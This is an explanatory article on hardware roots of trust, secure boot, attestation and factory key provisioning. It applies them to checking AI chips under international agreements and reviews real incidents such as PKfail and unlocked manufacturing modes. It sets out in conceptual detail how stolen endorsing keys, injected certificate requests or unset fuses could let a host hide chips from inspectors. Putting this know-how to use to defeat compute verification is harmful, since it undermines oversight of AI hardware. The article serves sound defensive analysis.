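# Leaked Signing Keys and Provisioning Failures in Hardware Roots of Trust

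## How a chip proves what it is and what software it runs

A hardware root of trust is the small part of a chip that everything else on the chip relies on and that nothing beneath it checks. It consists of fixed code, a few secret values and a bank of fuses, which are one-time programmable bits that cannot be changed back once written. Manufacturers build roots of trust into phones, games consoles, laptops, servers and AI chips, mostly for secure boot and attestation. Secure boot makes the chip run only firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) signed by an approved company. Attestation lets the chip produce a signed report identifying itself and the firmware it is running.

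Both proofs depend on secrets that people create outside the chip. Companies keep signing keys on their own premises, and factories write other keys and settings into each chip before it ships. If one of those keys leaks, or a factory sets a fuse wrongly, an attacker can get past the chip's protections even if its circuits have no flaws. Owners of ordinary servers already face this risk, but it would be a much greater concern for states that relied on signed reports from each other's chips to check an agreement on AI.

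The Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for attestation, *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), uses the term "root of trust" for components that somebody has to vouch for because nothing on the device produces evidence about them.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 384 bits, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file produces a very different hash, and it should be infeasible to build a second file with the same one. You can therefore check whether two firmware images are identical by comparing their hashes.

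A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key freely. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature from a message (in practice, from the message's hash), and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. Unless the algorithm is broken, the public key doesn't help anyone make new signatures. A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private key, whether the owner or a thief, signed that exact message.

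A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular company or device. The organization that signs it is called a certificate authority. Authorities often have certificates from higher authorities, so certificates form a chain. The chain ends at a root certificate, which its owner signs with its own key. Because no higher authority vouches for the root certificate, whoever checks the chain must already have a copy of it from a reliable source. Authorities also publish revocation lists of certificates they no longer vouch for.

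Companies should keep important private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs with them without releasing them. An intruder on the company's network might still get the HSM to sign something, but could not extract the key.

### Secure boot

A chip's firmware usually sits in flash memory, which an attacker may be able to rewrite. *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification from the Open Compute Project, describes how a chip can start safely from such memory. The project is an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment.

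1. During manufacture, the company writes the hash of its public key into the chip's fuses. The full key would also do, but an RSA key (a common type) takes 3,072 bits or more and its hash takes 384, and fuses are scarce.
2. At power-on the chip runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can alter after manufacture. This code copies the first piece of firmware, its signature and the company's full public key from flash into internal memory. Copying comes before checking, so that nobody can swap the firmware between the check and its use.
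3. The code hashes the public key and compares the result with the fuses. A match shows that this is the right key, even though it came out of untrusted storage.
4. The code uses the key to check the signature on the firmware, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid.
5. That firmware checks the next stage before running it, and so on up the chain.

If a check fails, the chip looks for another copy or goes into a recovery procedure, which has to check signatures too.

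The specification forbids designs that rely on a private key inside the device to approve firmware. The chip needs only the public key, so nobody can obtain a firmware signing key by taking chips apart. A leak has to come from the company or from someone it shared the key with. The arrangement also lets one private key serve millions of devices. That key can belong to someone other than the chip's designer. With Intel's Boot Guard, for example, the fused hash is of the computer maker's key.

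To limit the exposure, the Open Compute Project recommends that the key matching the fuses sign only a short list of other keys, which then sign the firmware. The company rarely needs its most important key and can keep it in an HSM with no network connection, while its build systems use the lesser keys every day. Old firmware may still have a valid signature despite a well-known security hole, so a second addition, a security version number kept as a counter in fuses, stops the chip from accepting anything older than a set version.

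Some designs require two signatures on firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open specification for a root of trust inside data-centre chips, requires one from the vendor and one from the chip's owner. If the fuses hold a hash of the owner's key, the chip will not start firmware that only the vendor has signed.

### Attestation

Secure boot blocks bad code before it runs, but this happens inside the chip, where an outsider can't see it. Attestation lets an outsider check what software the chip started. During startup, each stage records a hash of the next stage, called a measurement, before running it. Attestation doesn't block code by itself, but passes these measurements to an outside party, who evaluates them.

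The checker first sends the chip a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and the chip must include it in the report it signs. Otherwise, as *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains, an attacker could save a report from before the system was corrupted and send it again later. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but not that the measurements are. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have recorded them at start-up, long before anyone asked for them.

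AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, is a feature of server processors that shields a customer's virtual machine from the cloud company that runs it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes its reports in detail. A small security processor on the chip hashes the virtual machine's initial memory page by page and includes each result in the next calculation, so changing one byte or the order of the pages changes the final value. The security processor puts that value into a report of about one kilobyte, along with the chip's identity, its firmware versions and 64 bytes chosen by the customer, where the nonce goes. It then signs the report with the device key.

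A device key is a private key unique to one chip. The chip derives it from a unique device secret, a random value in its fuses. An AMD chip also mixes in its firmware version numbers, so it signs with a different key after an update.

The checker now has a signed report and needs evidence that the signing key is in a real AMD processor. The endorsing authority, a certificate authority usually run by the vendor, vouches that a device key belongs to a genuine chip. AMD keeps a root key in HSMs and uses it only to sign one intermediate key for each processor family. That intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip in the family. The checker compares the root certificate with a stored copy, verifies each signature down to the device key, checks the revocation list, and then verifies the signature on the report.

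This shows only that a genuine chip produced the report. The checker still has to compare the measurement with a reference measurement, which is the expected hash of approved software. It also has to inspect settings such as the debug switch, which must be off in real use.

The checker can work out a reference measurement (the expected hash of the software) alone if the source code is public and everyone who compiles it gets an identical result. Firmware is often secret, though. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) argues that in that case the checker takes the hash from the developer and learns only that something with this hash is running. The hash doesn't show that the software is safe, or even that it lacks a backdoor.

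### Four keys and what each one protects

Attestation and secure boot together depend on four kinds of private key. Losing one kind has very different results from losing another, so it is a mistake to group them all as "the vendor's keys", as people often do.

| Key | Who holds it | Chips that depend on it | What its loss permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | The chip vendor or the device maker, ideally in an HSM | Usually every chip in a product line | Running altered firmware on any of those chips |
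| Device key | Nobody; it should never leave the chip | One | Impersonating that chip |
| Endorsing authority's key | Usually the chip vendor, in an HSM | Every chip that the authority certifies | Inventing any number of chips |
| Key that signs reference measurements | The firmware's publisher, often the chip vendor | Every chip whose reports a checker compares with those measurements | Passing off altered firmware as approved |

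A leaked firmware signing key can also compromise attestation, depending on the chip's design. A thief with only that key can run altered firmware, but attestation may still expose it. In a chip that follows the CHIPS Alliance specification, read-only code hashes the first firmware before starting it and puts the hash in a certificate that the firmware cannot later change. Altered firmware produces an unfamiliar hash, so an attentive checker will reject the report. Designs in which updatable firmware writes the reports are more exposed. On AMD's processors, the security processor's firmware writes them, so anyone able to replace that firmware could make it report any measurement they liked.

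A thief with only the key for reference measurements has the opposite problem, because the checker would accept the altered firmware but secure boot would block it. With both keys, the attack succeeds even though all the hardware works correctly. The chip accepts the altered firmware, then measures and reports it accurately, and the checker finds a match. Birkholz and colleagues warn in general terms that anyone who can modify the reference values has compromised the whole process.

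In practice, a single company may control nearly everything needed to verify a chip. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the certificates for NVIDIA's graphics processors chain up to NVIDIA's own root, and a verifier fetches the reference measurements from an NVIDIA service.

### One stolen key in a fleet of 10,000 chips

A data centre might have 10,000 AI chips, each with its own device key and a certificate from the vendor's endorsing authority. Every week, an inspector would send each chip a challenge and expect a valid report back.

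If the operator extracted the device key of one chip, any computer with that key could sign reports in the chip's name, with any measurement. The operator could move the chip to a hidden site and keep answering the challenges sent to it, and the inspector's count would be wrong by one chip, or 0.01%. An inspector who found out would revoke that chip's certificate and could still rely on the other 9,999 reports. To hide 2,000 chips this way, the operator would have to extract 2,000 keys, which would take one team about five and a half years if each key took a day of laboratory work.

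Now suppose the operator has the endorsing authority's key instead. The operator can generate 2,000 new key pairs on a laptop within minutes and use the stolen key to sign a certificate for each, with the serial number of a chip that has gone elsewhere. The inspector receives 8,000 reports from real chips and 2,000 from the laptop, and every certificate is valid. Doing the same for 200,000 chips would hardly be more work. Repair is also harder, because forged and genuine certificates are signed with the same key, and revoking the authority invalidates them all. The inspector then has no usable reports until someone establishes by other means which keys are in real chips.

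One partial defence, described by Birkholz and colleagues, is for a checker to store the keys of particular devices and trust only those, instead of trusting every device that the endorser might vouch for. An inspector with a list of the original 10,000 public keys would notice 2,000 unfamiliar ones. But the list has to be right from the start, so the checker must either ask the endorser or carry out a security analysis of the devices. The list also needs upkeep because AMD's device keys change with the firmware version. Each update would require 10,000 new entries, and the inspector would again rely on AMD's certificates to fill them in. AMD also offers cloud companies an alternative signing key whose certificates leave out the chip's identity, as Asad and colleagues explain. Reports signed with that key show that a chip is genuine but not which chip it is, so they are a poor basis for counting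 chips.

### When the vendor answers to one of the parties

Commercial customers accept this concentration of keys because they trust the vendor. "The model trusts AMD," Asad and colleagues write of SEV-SNP, meaning that AMD has put no backdoor in the silicon, its root keys are secure, its security firmware has no exploitable flaw, and its servers hand out authentic certificates. Even Imamura, whose design removes the need to trust the software's developer, takes the chip vendor's root of trust and certificates as given, which is normal in the field. Trusting the vendor is sensible for a bank that rents cloud servers, because the vendor has a reputation to lose and no obvious reason to help the cloud company deceive the bank.

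Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators trust the recorder more than a logbook written by the crew because the manufacturer sealed it and someone other than the airline opens it. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows where attestation can fail, since the recorder's credibility depends partly on its manufacturer. Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation shifts trust to the vendor without removing the need for it.

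In an agreement between states, the host party is the state whose chips are under inspection, and the inspecting party is the state or body that checks them. The chip vendor may not be independent of the host party. If the vendor is based in the host party's territory, the government there may be able to give it orders, and nothing in the protocol prevents this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that a manufacturer and a spy agency could together issue attestations that pass every check. They could then add a fake device to a network, though this would not necessarily let them read what genuine devices are already protecting.

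In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) assume that a government may coordinate chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to all collude against the inspecting party. Several of the security experts they interviewed said they do not usually design against this threat. This assumption rules out most ordinary ways of gaining assurance, because they rely on trusting at least one of these actors.

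A vendor under orders could do most of the damage in the table without a leak, because it already owns the keys involved. The exception is copying a device key, which the vendor may never have held. If the vendor answers to the host party, it could certify chips that do not exist, or publish a reference measurement for firmware that conceals part of a chip's work. If it answers to the inspecting party, it could sign firmware that spies on the host party's chips or disables them, and secure boot would accept that firmware.

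SEV-SNP's security model also assumes that whoever houses the machine won't physically attack the chip. That may be a safe assumption about a cloud company with a business to protect. Under an agreement, however, the chips sit in the host party's buildings, where a state's laboratories could get access to them. Baker and colleagues list both untrusted supply chains and untrusted surroundings among the inherent difficulties of relying on features inside AI chips.

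They suggest that it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's keys and let a chosen inspector decide which firmware a chip will accept, as the vendor normally does. This would remove the need to trust the vendor with the firmware signing key, but the vendor would still hold the endorsing authority's key. An inspector that doubted the vendor would need some other reason to believe that 10,000 certificates stood for 10,000 chips.

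## How keys and fuses are programmed in the factory

Those certificates originate in a factory, where a test machine has each new chip create or receive its secret and then sends the chip's public key to the vendor for signing. Most chip companies keep the details confidential, but two open designs have public procedures. One is Caliptra, the root of trust for data-centre chips. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server products, according to its main specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2024; revised as version 2.0 in July 2025). The other is OpenTitan, a small dedicated security chip whose production version went into fabrication in early 2025, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). The part of Caliptra that controls its manufacturing states is based on OpenTitan's, according to *Provisioning Flows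 for Caliptra Subsystem* by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues.

The public documents describe what the chip and the test machine do but leave factory security to the vendor. CHIPS Alliance calls operational security during manufacturing critical, because an eavesdropper could steal the secrets, but considers it outside the specification's scope.

### The companies behind one vendor

A chain of companies often does the work that customers attribute to a single vendor. OpenTitan uses the term "silicon creator" for the whole chain, which may be one firm or several. A design company prepares the chip's layout. A foundry makes the chips on wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) and runs the first electrical tests. A test house packages the chips and does the final tests. Another company may manage provisioning, which means writing keys, certificates and security settings into each chip.

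These companies have different opportunities to cheat. The foundry receives the complete layout, including any secret values built into the circuits. The test house connects working chips to its machines and relays their messages to whoever signs the certificates.

### From Raw to Prod

A Caliptra chip comes off the production line with every fuse at zero. Its fuses later record a lifecycle state, which determines how much an outsider can see and change through the debug port. Storing the state in fuses means it survives a restart and can only move forward. Most state changes require a token, which works like a password. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a chip's progress through four main states as if one machine at final test did all the work, though a vendor can spread the steps over several sites.

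In the **raw** state, the chip does almost nothing. The tester (the factory's automated test machine) can reach only the lifecycle controller, the circuit that manages the chip's states. The tester needs a token to go further. A chip with blank fuses can't have its own token, so the designers build the same one into the circuits of every chip. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes its version as a secret shared by all devices. Someone who learned the token could unlock any raw chip but wouldn't find a device key, because the chip doesn't have one yet.

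In the **TestUnlocked** state, the tester can access the chip's processors and internal test circuits to find defects. It also writes the 16-byte tokens for later state changes and a 64-byte password hash that guards debugging in the next state. Because the value is a hash, reading the fuse would not reveal the password. The design has eight TestUnlocked states, each with a matching TestLocked state in which the chip is nearly as inert as in Raw. A company can lock chips before transport and unlock them on arrival. OpenTitan's wafers travel locked from the foundry to the test house.

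OpenTitan's hardware prevents anyone from writing root secrets while a chip is in a test state, since someone with test access could read them back out.

Most of the security settings are written in the **Manuf** (manufacturing) state. Access through the debug port is narrower, and reaching the processors requires the password from the previous stage. The tester writes the 48-byte hash of the vendor's public key for firmware, and there is room for 16 such hashes. It also writes the details for the chip's certificate and the hashes of up to eight sets of debugging keys. The unique device secret is also written in this state.

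One fuse in this group disables the security version number check, which prevents the chip from running old firmware. If a tester sets that bit by mistake, the chip will permanently accept firmware with known vulnerabilities, as long as the signature is valid.

**Prod** is the state for normal use. The debug port is closed, but the vendor can reopen it with a signature. In CHIPS Alliance's procedure for version 2.1, the chip sends its identifier and a random challenge, and the vendor signs both with a debugging key. The chip's read-only code compares the key with the hash in the fuses and checks the signature before opening the port. The vendor can therefore investigate faults in the field, but has one more kind of private key to protect.

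OpenTitan's designers rejected such a feature as too dangerous, because someone with debug access could take over the chip without its processor detecting it. An OpenTitan chip in production can regain full debugging only by moving permanently to a state for returned chips, which requires a token unique to that chip. A vendor can choose a variant of Prod, called ProdEnd, that prevents this move.

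Caliptra and OpenTitan are both designed to keep debugging from exposing the real device key. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, Caliptra replaces its secrets with fixed placeholder values when it enters debug mode. OpenTitan derives its keys partly from the chip's lifecycle state, so a chip open for debugging gets different keys than it does in normal use.

### Locking the fuses

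A fuse can change from zero to one but never back, so someone who reached the fuses after the factory had finished could still set the remaining zeros to ones and damage a key hash or turn on an unwanted option. To prevent this, Caliptra divides its fuse memory into partitions, each with a field for a digest, a short value that the chip calculates from the partition's contents. Writing the digest locks the partition, and the hardware then rejects every change for the life of the chip, except that some partitions allow a complete erasure when the chip is retired.

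The order matters because a tester that locks a partition too early can't correct an omission. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* also warns that writing the same fuse word twice can make its error-correcting bits inconsistent and ruin the chip. The vendor leaves a few partitions open for later use, including those for the security version number, key revocation and random values that an owner can add.

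Locking prevents the secrets from being overwritten, but they also need protection from being read. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) allows only dedicated hardware to read them in a production chip, which excludes all firmware, including the read-only startup code. OpenTitan lets software read the secret partitions during provisioning, until the tester marks the chip as personalized, meaning that it has its identity. After that, only hardware can use them.

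### Three ways to create the secret

The unique device secret in current Caliptra chips is 512 bits. A draft of version 2.1 from CHIPS Alliance gives 384 bits in one paragraph, but has the chip read a 512-bit value in the steps that follow. The version 2.0 text and the specification for the 2.1 startup code give 512 bits throughout, and the fuse map for version 2.1.1 reserves 64 bytes (512 bits).

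The same draft lists three ways to create the secret: the chip generates it, an outside device supplies it, or the chip combines its own random number with a value from the factory. The corrected text has only the first two, and the 2.1 startup code has no step for mixing in a factory value. The mixed method is still worth comparing with the others because each method gives different people a chance to keep a copy of the secret.

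A chip can generate its own secret number. The tester sets a flag and restarts the chip. The read-only code then confirms that the chip is in the Manuf state, reads a 512-bit number from the internal random number generator, writes it to the fuses and locks the partition. The number doesn't have to pass through the tester or any other outside machine, so the factory has no natural opportunity to copy it.

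The remaining concern is the quality of the random numbers. The startup code runs health tests on the generator, one of which fails if the same bit comes up 41 times in a row. These tests catch broken hardware, but they would miss a generator deliberately designed to produce random-looking numbers that its designer could predict. The designer could then learn the keys without copying anything in the factory.

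When the secret is injected from outside, an HSM or other machine generates the 512 bits and sends them to the chip's fuses. The HSM's operator may be able to keep a copy. Anyone who controls the equipment between the HSM and the chip may also be able to, unless the secret is encrypted in transit. CHIPS Alliance lets vendors choose the delivery method, but advises them to consider whether this equipment could give several chips the same secret, which would make those chips indistinguishable.

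OpenTitan's injection procedure removes part of this risk. The chip first generates a temporary key pair and sends out the public key. A provisioning appliance, which is a local server with an HSM attached, creates the secrets and encrypts them so that only that chip can read them. The tester passes on the encrypted data but can't decrypt it. But the appliance had the secrets in readable form, and the buyer has to trust that it deleted them.

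The mixed method combines a value from the factory with a random number generated on the chip. If the two are combined soundly, neither stealing the factory's value nor predicting the chip's random number is enough to recover the key. This makes it the most attractive of the three methods for parties who distrust each other, and it is unfortunate that the current text omits it.

OpenTitan also builds its root key from several inputs: a secret from the fuses, another from flash memory, the lifecycle state, the device identifier and a constant built into the design. Someone who copied only the fuses would lack the secret from flash. But this doesn't give the protection of the mixed method, because the device's secrets all come from one source, which is the appliance in the injection procedure and the chip itself in the other.

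In Caliptra, someone who has a copy of what went into the fuses also needs an obfuscation key to impersonate a chip. The fuses hold the secret in encrypted form, and the hardware decrypts it at each cold start with this key, which is built into the design and shared by a whole class of chips. The companies that designed the chip may know the key, and the foundry receives the layout that contains it. The key therefore protects better against a dishonest technician at the test house than against the vendor itself.

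A buyer can't tell whether a secret came from an HSM or from the chip itself. Random numbers from the two look the same, and the certificate fields that CHIPS Alliance prescribes don't record the secret's origin.

### From the secret to a certificate

The device key follows from the secret by a fixed calculation. Caliptra uses a key derivation function, a one-way function that turns a secret and a label into a new secret. In simplified form:

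> intermediate value = KDF(device secret, "idevid_cdi")
>
> seed = KDF(intermediate value, "idevid_ecc_key")
>
> private key, public key = KeyGen(seed)

A similar branch produces a second key pair for ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The chip erases the device secret from its working memory after the first step. The same secret always gives the same private key, so the chip can recompute the key at each start instead of storing it. Anyone who has the decrypted secret can also compute the key on an ordinary computer. At each start, the chip uses this factory key to certify further keys, which it uses to attest to the firmware it is running.

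The public key then needs a certificate. While the chip is still in Manuf, the process in version 2 runs as follows:

1. The tester asks for a certificate request through the debug port and lets the chip start.
2. The chip's read-only code derives the key pair and puts the public key into a certificate request, a standard message asking an authority to certify a key. It signs the request with the private key.
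3. The chip adds a message authentication code. This is a short tag calculated from the message and a secret key, and a recipient with the same secret key can recalculate it.
4. The tester reads the request out of the chip and forwards it to an HSM, which should be on an isolated network.
5. The HSM checks the tag. If it is correct, the HSM signs the certificate with the endorsing authority's key.
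6. The tester can store the certificate in memory near the chip, or the vendor can keep it in a service that customers consult. The tester then moves the chip to Prod.

The certificate expires on December 31, 9999, and the vendor can't renew it, so decisions made on the production line must remain correct for as long as anyone relies on the chip.

This process also limits how well the vendor can protect the endorsing authority's key. The vendor can keep its root key offline and use it a few times a year, but an intermediate key has to be available to the factory to sign a certificate for every chip. In OpenTitan's procedure, the appliance on the factory floor receives what it needs to sign with such a key. Someone who controlled the appliance could do harm without extracting the key, by having the appliance sign additional certificates.

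### An impostor on the production line

Step 3 is new in version 2.0. In version 1.0 the chip signed its request but added no tag, and CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that someone between the chip and the authority could submit their own request. The signature doesn't prevent this, because it proves only that the sender has the private key matching the public key in the request, and an impostor can generate both keys.

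The impostor could replace a real chip's request with its own. The authority would then certify the laptop's key under the chip's name, and the real chip would receive a certificate that didn't match its own key. OpenTitan's injection procedure ends with a test that would catch this, because it checks that the finished chip's public key matches its certificate. Without such a test, the customer would discover the mismatch when first checking a report from the chip.

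Adding requests would be more dangerous. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 chips and someone at the test house secretly adds 2,000 requests from a laptop. The authority signs 12,000 valid certificates, and all 10,000 chips work. This has the same result as stealing the endorsing authority's key, except that the impostor can request false certificates only while they have access. The only trace is in the records, where the certificates outnumber the chips.

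The tag in version 2.0 makes both attacks harder. An impostor at the test house now needs the key used to calculate it, which is in the chip and the HSM. But if the vendor builds the same key into every chip of a model, an attacker who extracts it once can authenticate any number of false requests. The vendor can also always produce correct tags. Finally, the tag carries no information about the device secret's history, so a chip whose secret someone copied during injection will still send an authentic request.

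CHIPS Alliance notes that vendors have incentives to address these threats, since they use the same certificate chain for handling returned chips and for confidential computing. Those incentives are much weaker if the vendor's own government wants the extra certificates, because an impostor acting for that government would not harm the vendor's other business.

### OpenTitan's assumption that two companies won't collude

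OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* is unusually explicit about who is trusted with device secrets and the keys that sign certificates. The foundry and the test house are not trusted to keep either confidential. On the factory floor, only the provisioning appliance and the chip may handle them.

The appliance therefore needs a way to recognize a genuine chip before the chip has a certificate. OpenTitan uses an authentication function, which gives the chip and the appliance a shared key. The chip sends its identifier and public key with a tag made from the shared key, much as in Caliptra 2.0, and the appliance stops the process if the tag is wrong.

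The security of that function assumes that the foundry and the test house do not collude to attack it. The document says "some mitigations are considered" but doesn't describe them, and the function's details are not public. The assumption is probably needed because the two companies have different access. The foundry could study the layout for the ingredients of the shared key but has no connection to the appliance at the test house, while the test house has that connection but not the layout. Together they could calculate valid tags for chips that don't exist.

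OpenTitan can make such fraud harder by tracking chips between the two sites. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* explains that each chip receives a unique 256-bit identifier early in manufacturing, for example at wafer test. A cloud service can collect these identifiers and send them in encrypted form to the appliance as a list of the chips to expect. An impostor would then need an identifier from the list, and an obvious choice would be one from a chip that later failed its tests. The list also depends on the foundry's honesty, because it originates there.

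A company that buys from a foundry in one country and a test house in another can reasonably assume that the two won't collude, because they are separate businesses and each would risk its reputation for little gain. The assumption fails if one government can direct both, and an inspecting party has to plan for that case. Placing the two steps in rival countries would make the assumption more credible, though neither design requires this.

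OpenTitan's procedure also relies on the firmware signing key. The tester loads provisioning software onto the chip, which runs it only if its signature is valid. That software can read the secret partitions at this stage, so someone with a stolen signing key and access to the production line could replace it with a version that sends out every secret it creates. Caliptra's on-chip method is safer in this respect because read-only code does the provisioning.

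### Who endorses the chip

Someone other than the vendor can sign the certificates. Trippel and colleagues, of Google and Microsoft, distinguish three arrangements for Caliptra chips.

A cloud company that designs chips for its own data centres is both their vendor and their owner. It runs the provisioning equipment, creates the secrets and certifies the keys, either in the factory or later from a secure database of requests. For its own purposes, the company does not need outsiders to trust the certificates. An outside inspector, however, would have to rely entirely on evidence that the company had issued about its own chips.

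A vendor that builds chips for one owner creates the secrets and collects the certificate requests, but sends the requests to the owner over a secure channel. The chips ship without certificates, and the owner certifies them on arrival. The owner can compare the requests with the chips and refuse any request that has no matching chip, so it would refuse the 2,000 additional requests in the example above. This check doesn't protect the owner against a vendor that kept copies of the secrets, because the owner would be certifying keys that the vendor can also use.

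For chips sold on the open market, the vendor does all the provisioning and ships them with certificates. The buyer has the least work and the least control. AI chips bought from a catalogue would normally arrive this way.

Under the second arrangement, the authority that vouches for a chip can be separate from the company that makes it. In principle, an inspecting party could take the owner's role and certify the chips itself. It would then control the endorsing authority's key but still depend on the vendor for the secret in each chip.

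Buyers on the open market may soon have something similar. CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced a talk by engineers from Google and AMD on a specification that lets data-centre operators install their own certificates on a chip after delivery. The chip generates a new key pair and sends a request tied to its existing identity and to measurements of its current state. This first request depends on the vendor's certificate, but everyday checks no longer need it. Anyone with a copy of the factory secret could try to impersonate the chip during the request, so the operator should make it with the chip physically in hand.

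### Which mistakes a chip can reveal

Each time the chip starts, Caliptra's read-only code writes a certificate that describes the chip's settings. According to CHIPS Alliance, the certificate carries a warning flag if the chip is still in the manufacturing state or open for debugging. It also contains a hash of several settings, including the vendor's and owner's key hashes and the fuse that disables the version check. A verifier who knows the expected values can calculate their hash and compare it with the one in the certificate.

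Factories do ship chips with steps unfinished, and these reports can reveal the resulting wrong settings. Copying a secret changes nothing in the chip, so the reports can't reveal that it happened. The table's positive answers also assume that the report comes from the chip itself, but someone with a copy of the secret could forge a report showing perfect settings. Failures that leave no sign in the chip are therefore more serious, and finding them requires auditing the factory and its records.

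| Step | Possible failure | Does it show in the finished chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Someone copies the obfuscation key or the key for authenticating requests | No |
| Testing the wafer | Someone records the tokens for later state changes | No |
| Moving chips between sites | Chips go missing | No; only a count of the chips reveals it |
| Writing the vendor's key hash | The tester writes the hash of a wrong key or a test key | Yes, if the checker knows the right hash |
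| Writing the version-check setting | The tester switches the check off | Yes, if the checker compares the settings hash |
| Writing the debugging key hashes | Someone inserts their own key | Not in the startup certificate |
| Creating the device secret | Someone keeps a copy, or can predict the random numbers | No |
| Creating the device secret | Several chips get the same secret | Yes, if someone compares their public keys |
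| Locking the partitions | The tester skips a lock | Not in the startup certificate; an inspection of the fuse memory could show it |
| Forwarding the certificate request | An impostor replaces the chip's request | Yes; the certificate doesn't match the chip's key |
| Forwarding the certificate request | An impostor adds requests for chips that don't exist | No; only a comparison of certificates with chips reveals it |
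| Signing the certificate | Someone has the HSM certify invented keys | No; only the HSM's records might reveal it |
| Moving the chip to Prod | The tester leaves the chip in Manuf | Yes; the startup certificate carries a warning flag |

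## Chips shipped with unfinished fuses or test keys

Large manufacturers have shipped computers with security fuses still blank, or with keys that a supplier had provided only for testing. The flaw was present when the machines left the factory and did not depend on anyone stealing anything. Because the machines worked normally, it could go unnoticed for years.

### Apple laptops left in manufacturing mode

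Intel's chipsets contain a small separate computer, the Management Engine, which runs its own firmware underneath the operating system. Computer makers set it up in what Intel calls manufacturing mode, which resembles the Manuf state of a Caliptra chip. In a post quoted in inks' *Intel ME Manufacturing Mode* (2018), the security company Positive Technologies explains that makers should close this mode before sale because it gives access to critical fuses, including those that store the settings for Boot Guard, Intel's hardware secure boot, and the hash of the key it relies on.

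Positive Technologies researchers Maxim Goryachy and Mark Ermolov found that Apple had sold MacBook Pro laptops with Intel's manufacturing mode still enabled. The Lenovo laptops they tested didn't have the problem, so the fault lay in Apple's production process rather than Intel's design. According to the researchers, an attacker with administrator rights could install a vulnerable version of the Management Engine's firmware, exploit it, and then control the laptop with no chance of detection.

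Apple fixed the fault, CVE-2018-4251, in June 2018 with macOS 10.13.5, according to AppleInsider's *Apple left Intel processor management and testing tools unlocked for years*, though Positive Technologies names version 10.13.4. A software update could close the open mode, but it couldn't have reversed any fuse that someone had already written.

### AMD's secure boot left switched off

Platform Secure Boot is AMD's equivalent of Boot Guard. The chip's security processor starts first and keeps the main cores from running while it checks the firmware. It checks AMD's root key against a stored hash, uses that key to check the computer maker's key, and uses the maker's key to check the first part of the firmware. Fuses record who made the machine, whether the feature is on, and whether the settings are final.

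A machine whose firmware includes the feature writes these fuses automatically the first time it starts. If the maker builds the firmware without the feature, the fuses stay blank and the machine still starts.

*Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024), by the security company IOActive, reports that almost none of the machines the company tested had the feature on. On a Lenovo IdeaPad, for example, the fuses were blank, and the firmware lacked both the maker's key and the signature that the security processor would check. The paper concludes that the maker may have turned the feature off when building the firmware. If so, the decision would have been made in a software department, and nobody on the production line could have noticed or corrected it.

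An intruder who controls the operating system of such a machine and finds a way to write to its flash memory can install altered firmware. The operating system can't detect the altered firmware, which may survive ordinary firmware updates.

Acer told IOActive that the feature was optional and that other protections, including UEFI Secure Boot, already covered the risk. This argument is weak because the firmware in flash carries out the UEFI checks, so someone who has replaced that firmware can remove them. Lenovo said it had made the feature standard on its consumer laptops in 2022 but didn't want to enable it on older ones, because unexpected faults would frustrate customers. That is more reasonable, because a blown fuse can't be undone if the update goes wrong. Huawei said it had no plans to change anything and asked IOActive not to publish.

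IOActive also found a problem on one of the few machines with the feature on, a Lenovo ThinkPad. AMD's part of the check worked, but Lenovo's firmware failed to check one region of code in the next stage, and the researchers were able to put their own code there. Lenovo issued updates. IOActive names only laptops, so its results may not apply to servers.

### Why an attacker can set a blank fuse

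A chip normally authenticates its maker by checking a signature against the key hash in its fuses. Until someone writes that hash, the chip cannot verify who is entitled to set the blank fuses, so it has to accept instructions from anyone who can reach them.

An attacker who reaches the unset fuses first can make the weakness permanent. According to IOActive, an attacker on an AMD machine can leave the fuse that enables secure boot at zero and set the fuse that locks the configuration, so the owner can never turn secure boot on. Another researcher had earlier found a similar problem with Intel's Boot Guard.

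An attacker could instead write the hash of their own key. Intel's manufacturing mode gives access to that setting, so the attacker could in principle make a computer reject its maker's firmware and accept only their own. This would be harder on AMD machines, because the security processor also requires AMD's signature on the maker's key.

In both cases, brief access has a permanent effect. An intruder might control a machine for an hour before the owner wipes the disk and rewrites the flash memory, but the fuses will stay as the intruder left them. A fuse doesn't record who wrote it or when, so an investigator may be unable to tell an attack from a factory error.

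A good factory procedure avoids this by locking even the fuses that the maker doesn't intend to use. An inspecting party should treat any unlocked fuse as under the host party's control, because the host has the chips and can write to the fuse at any time.

### PKfail: test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST"

A device can also leave the factory with every setting filled in, but with a sample value in one of them. The largest known case is PKfail, which involves UEFI, the standard for the firmware that starts most PCs and servers.

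UEFI has its own Secure Boot, which takes over after a hardware check such as Boot Guard and decides which operating system loaders may run. It relies on four sets of data in rewritable flash memory:

- the Platform Key, whose private half can authorize changes to the next set
- the Key Exchange Keys, which can authorize changes to the two lists below
- a list of approved keys and programs
- a list of forbidden ones

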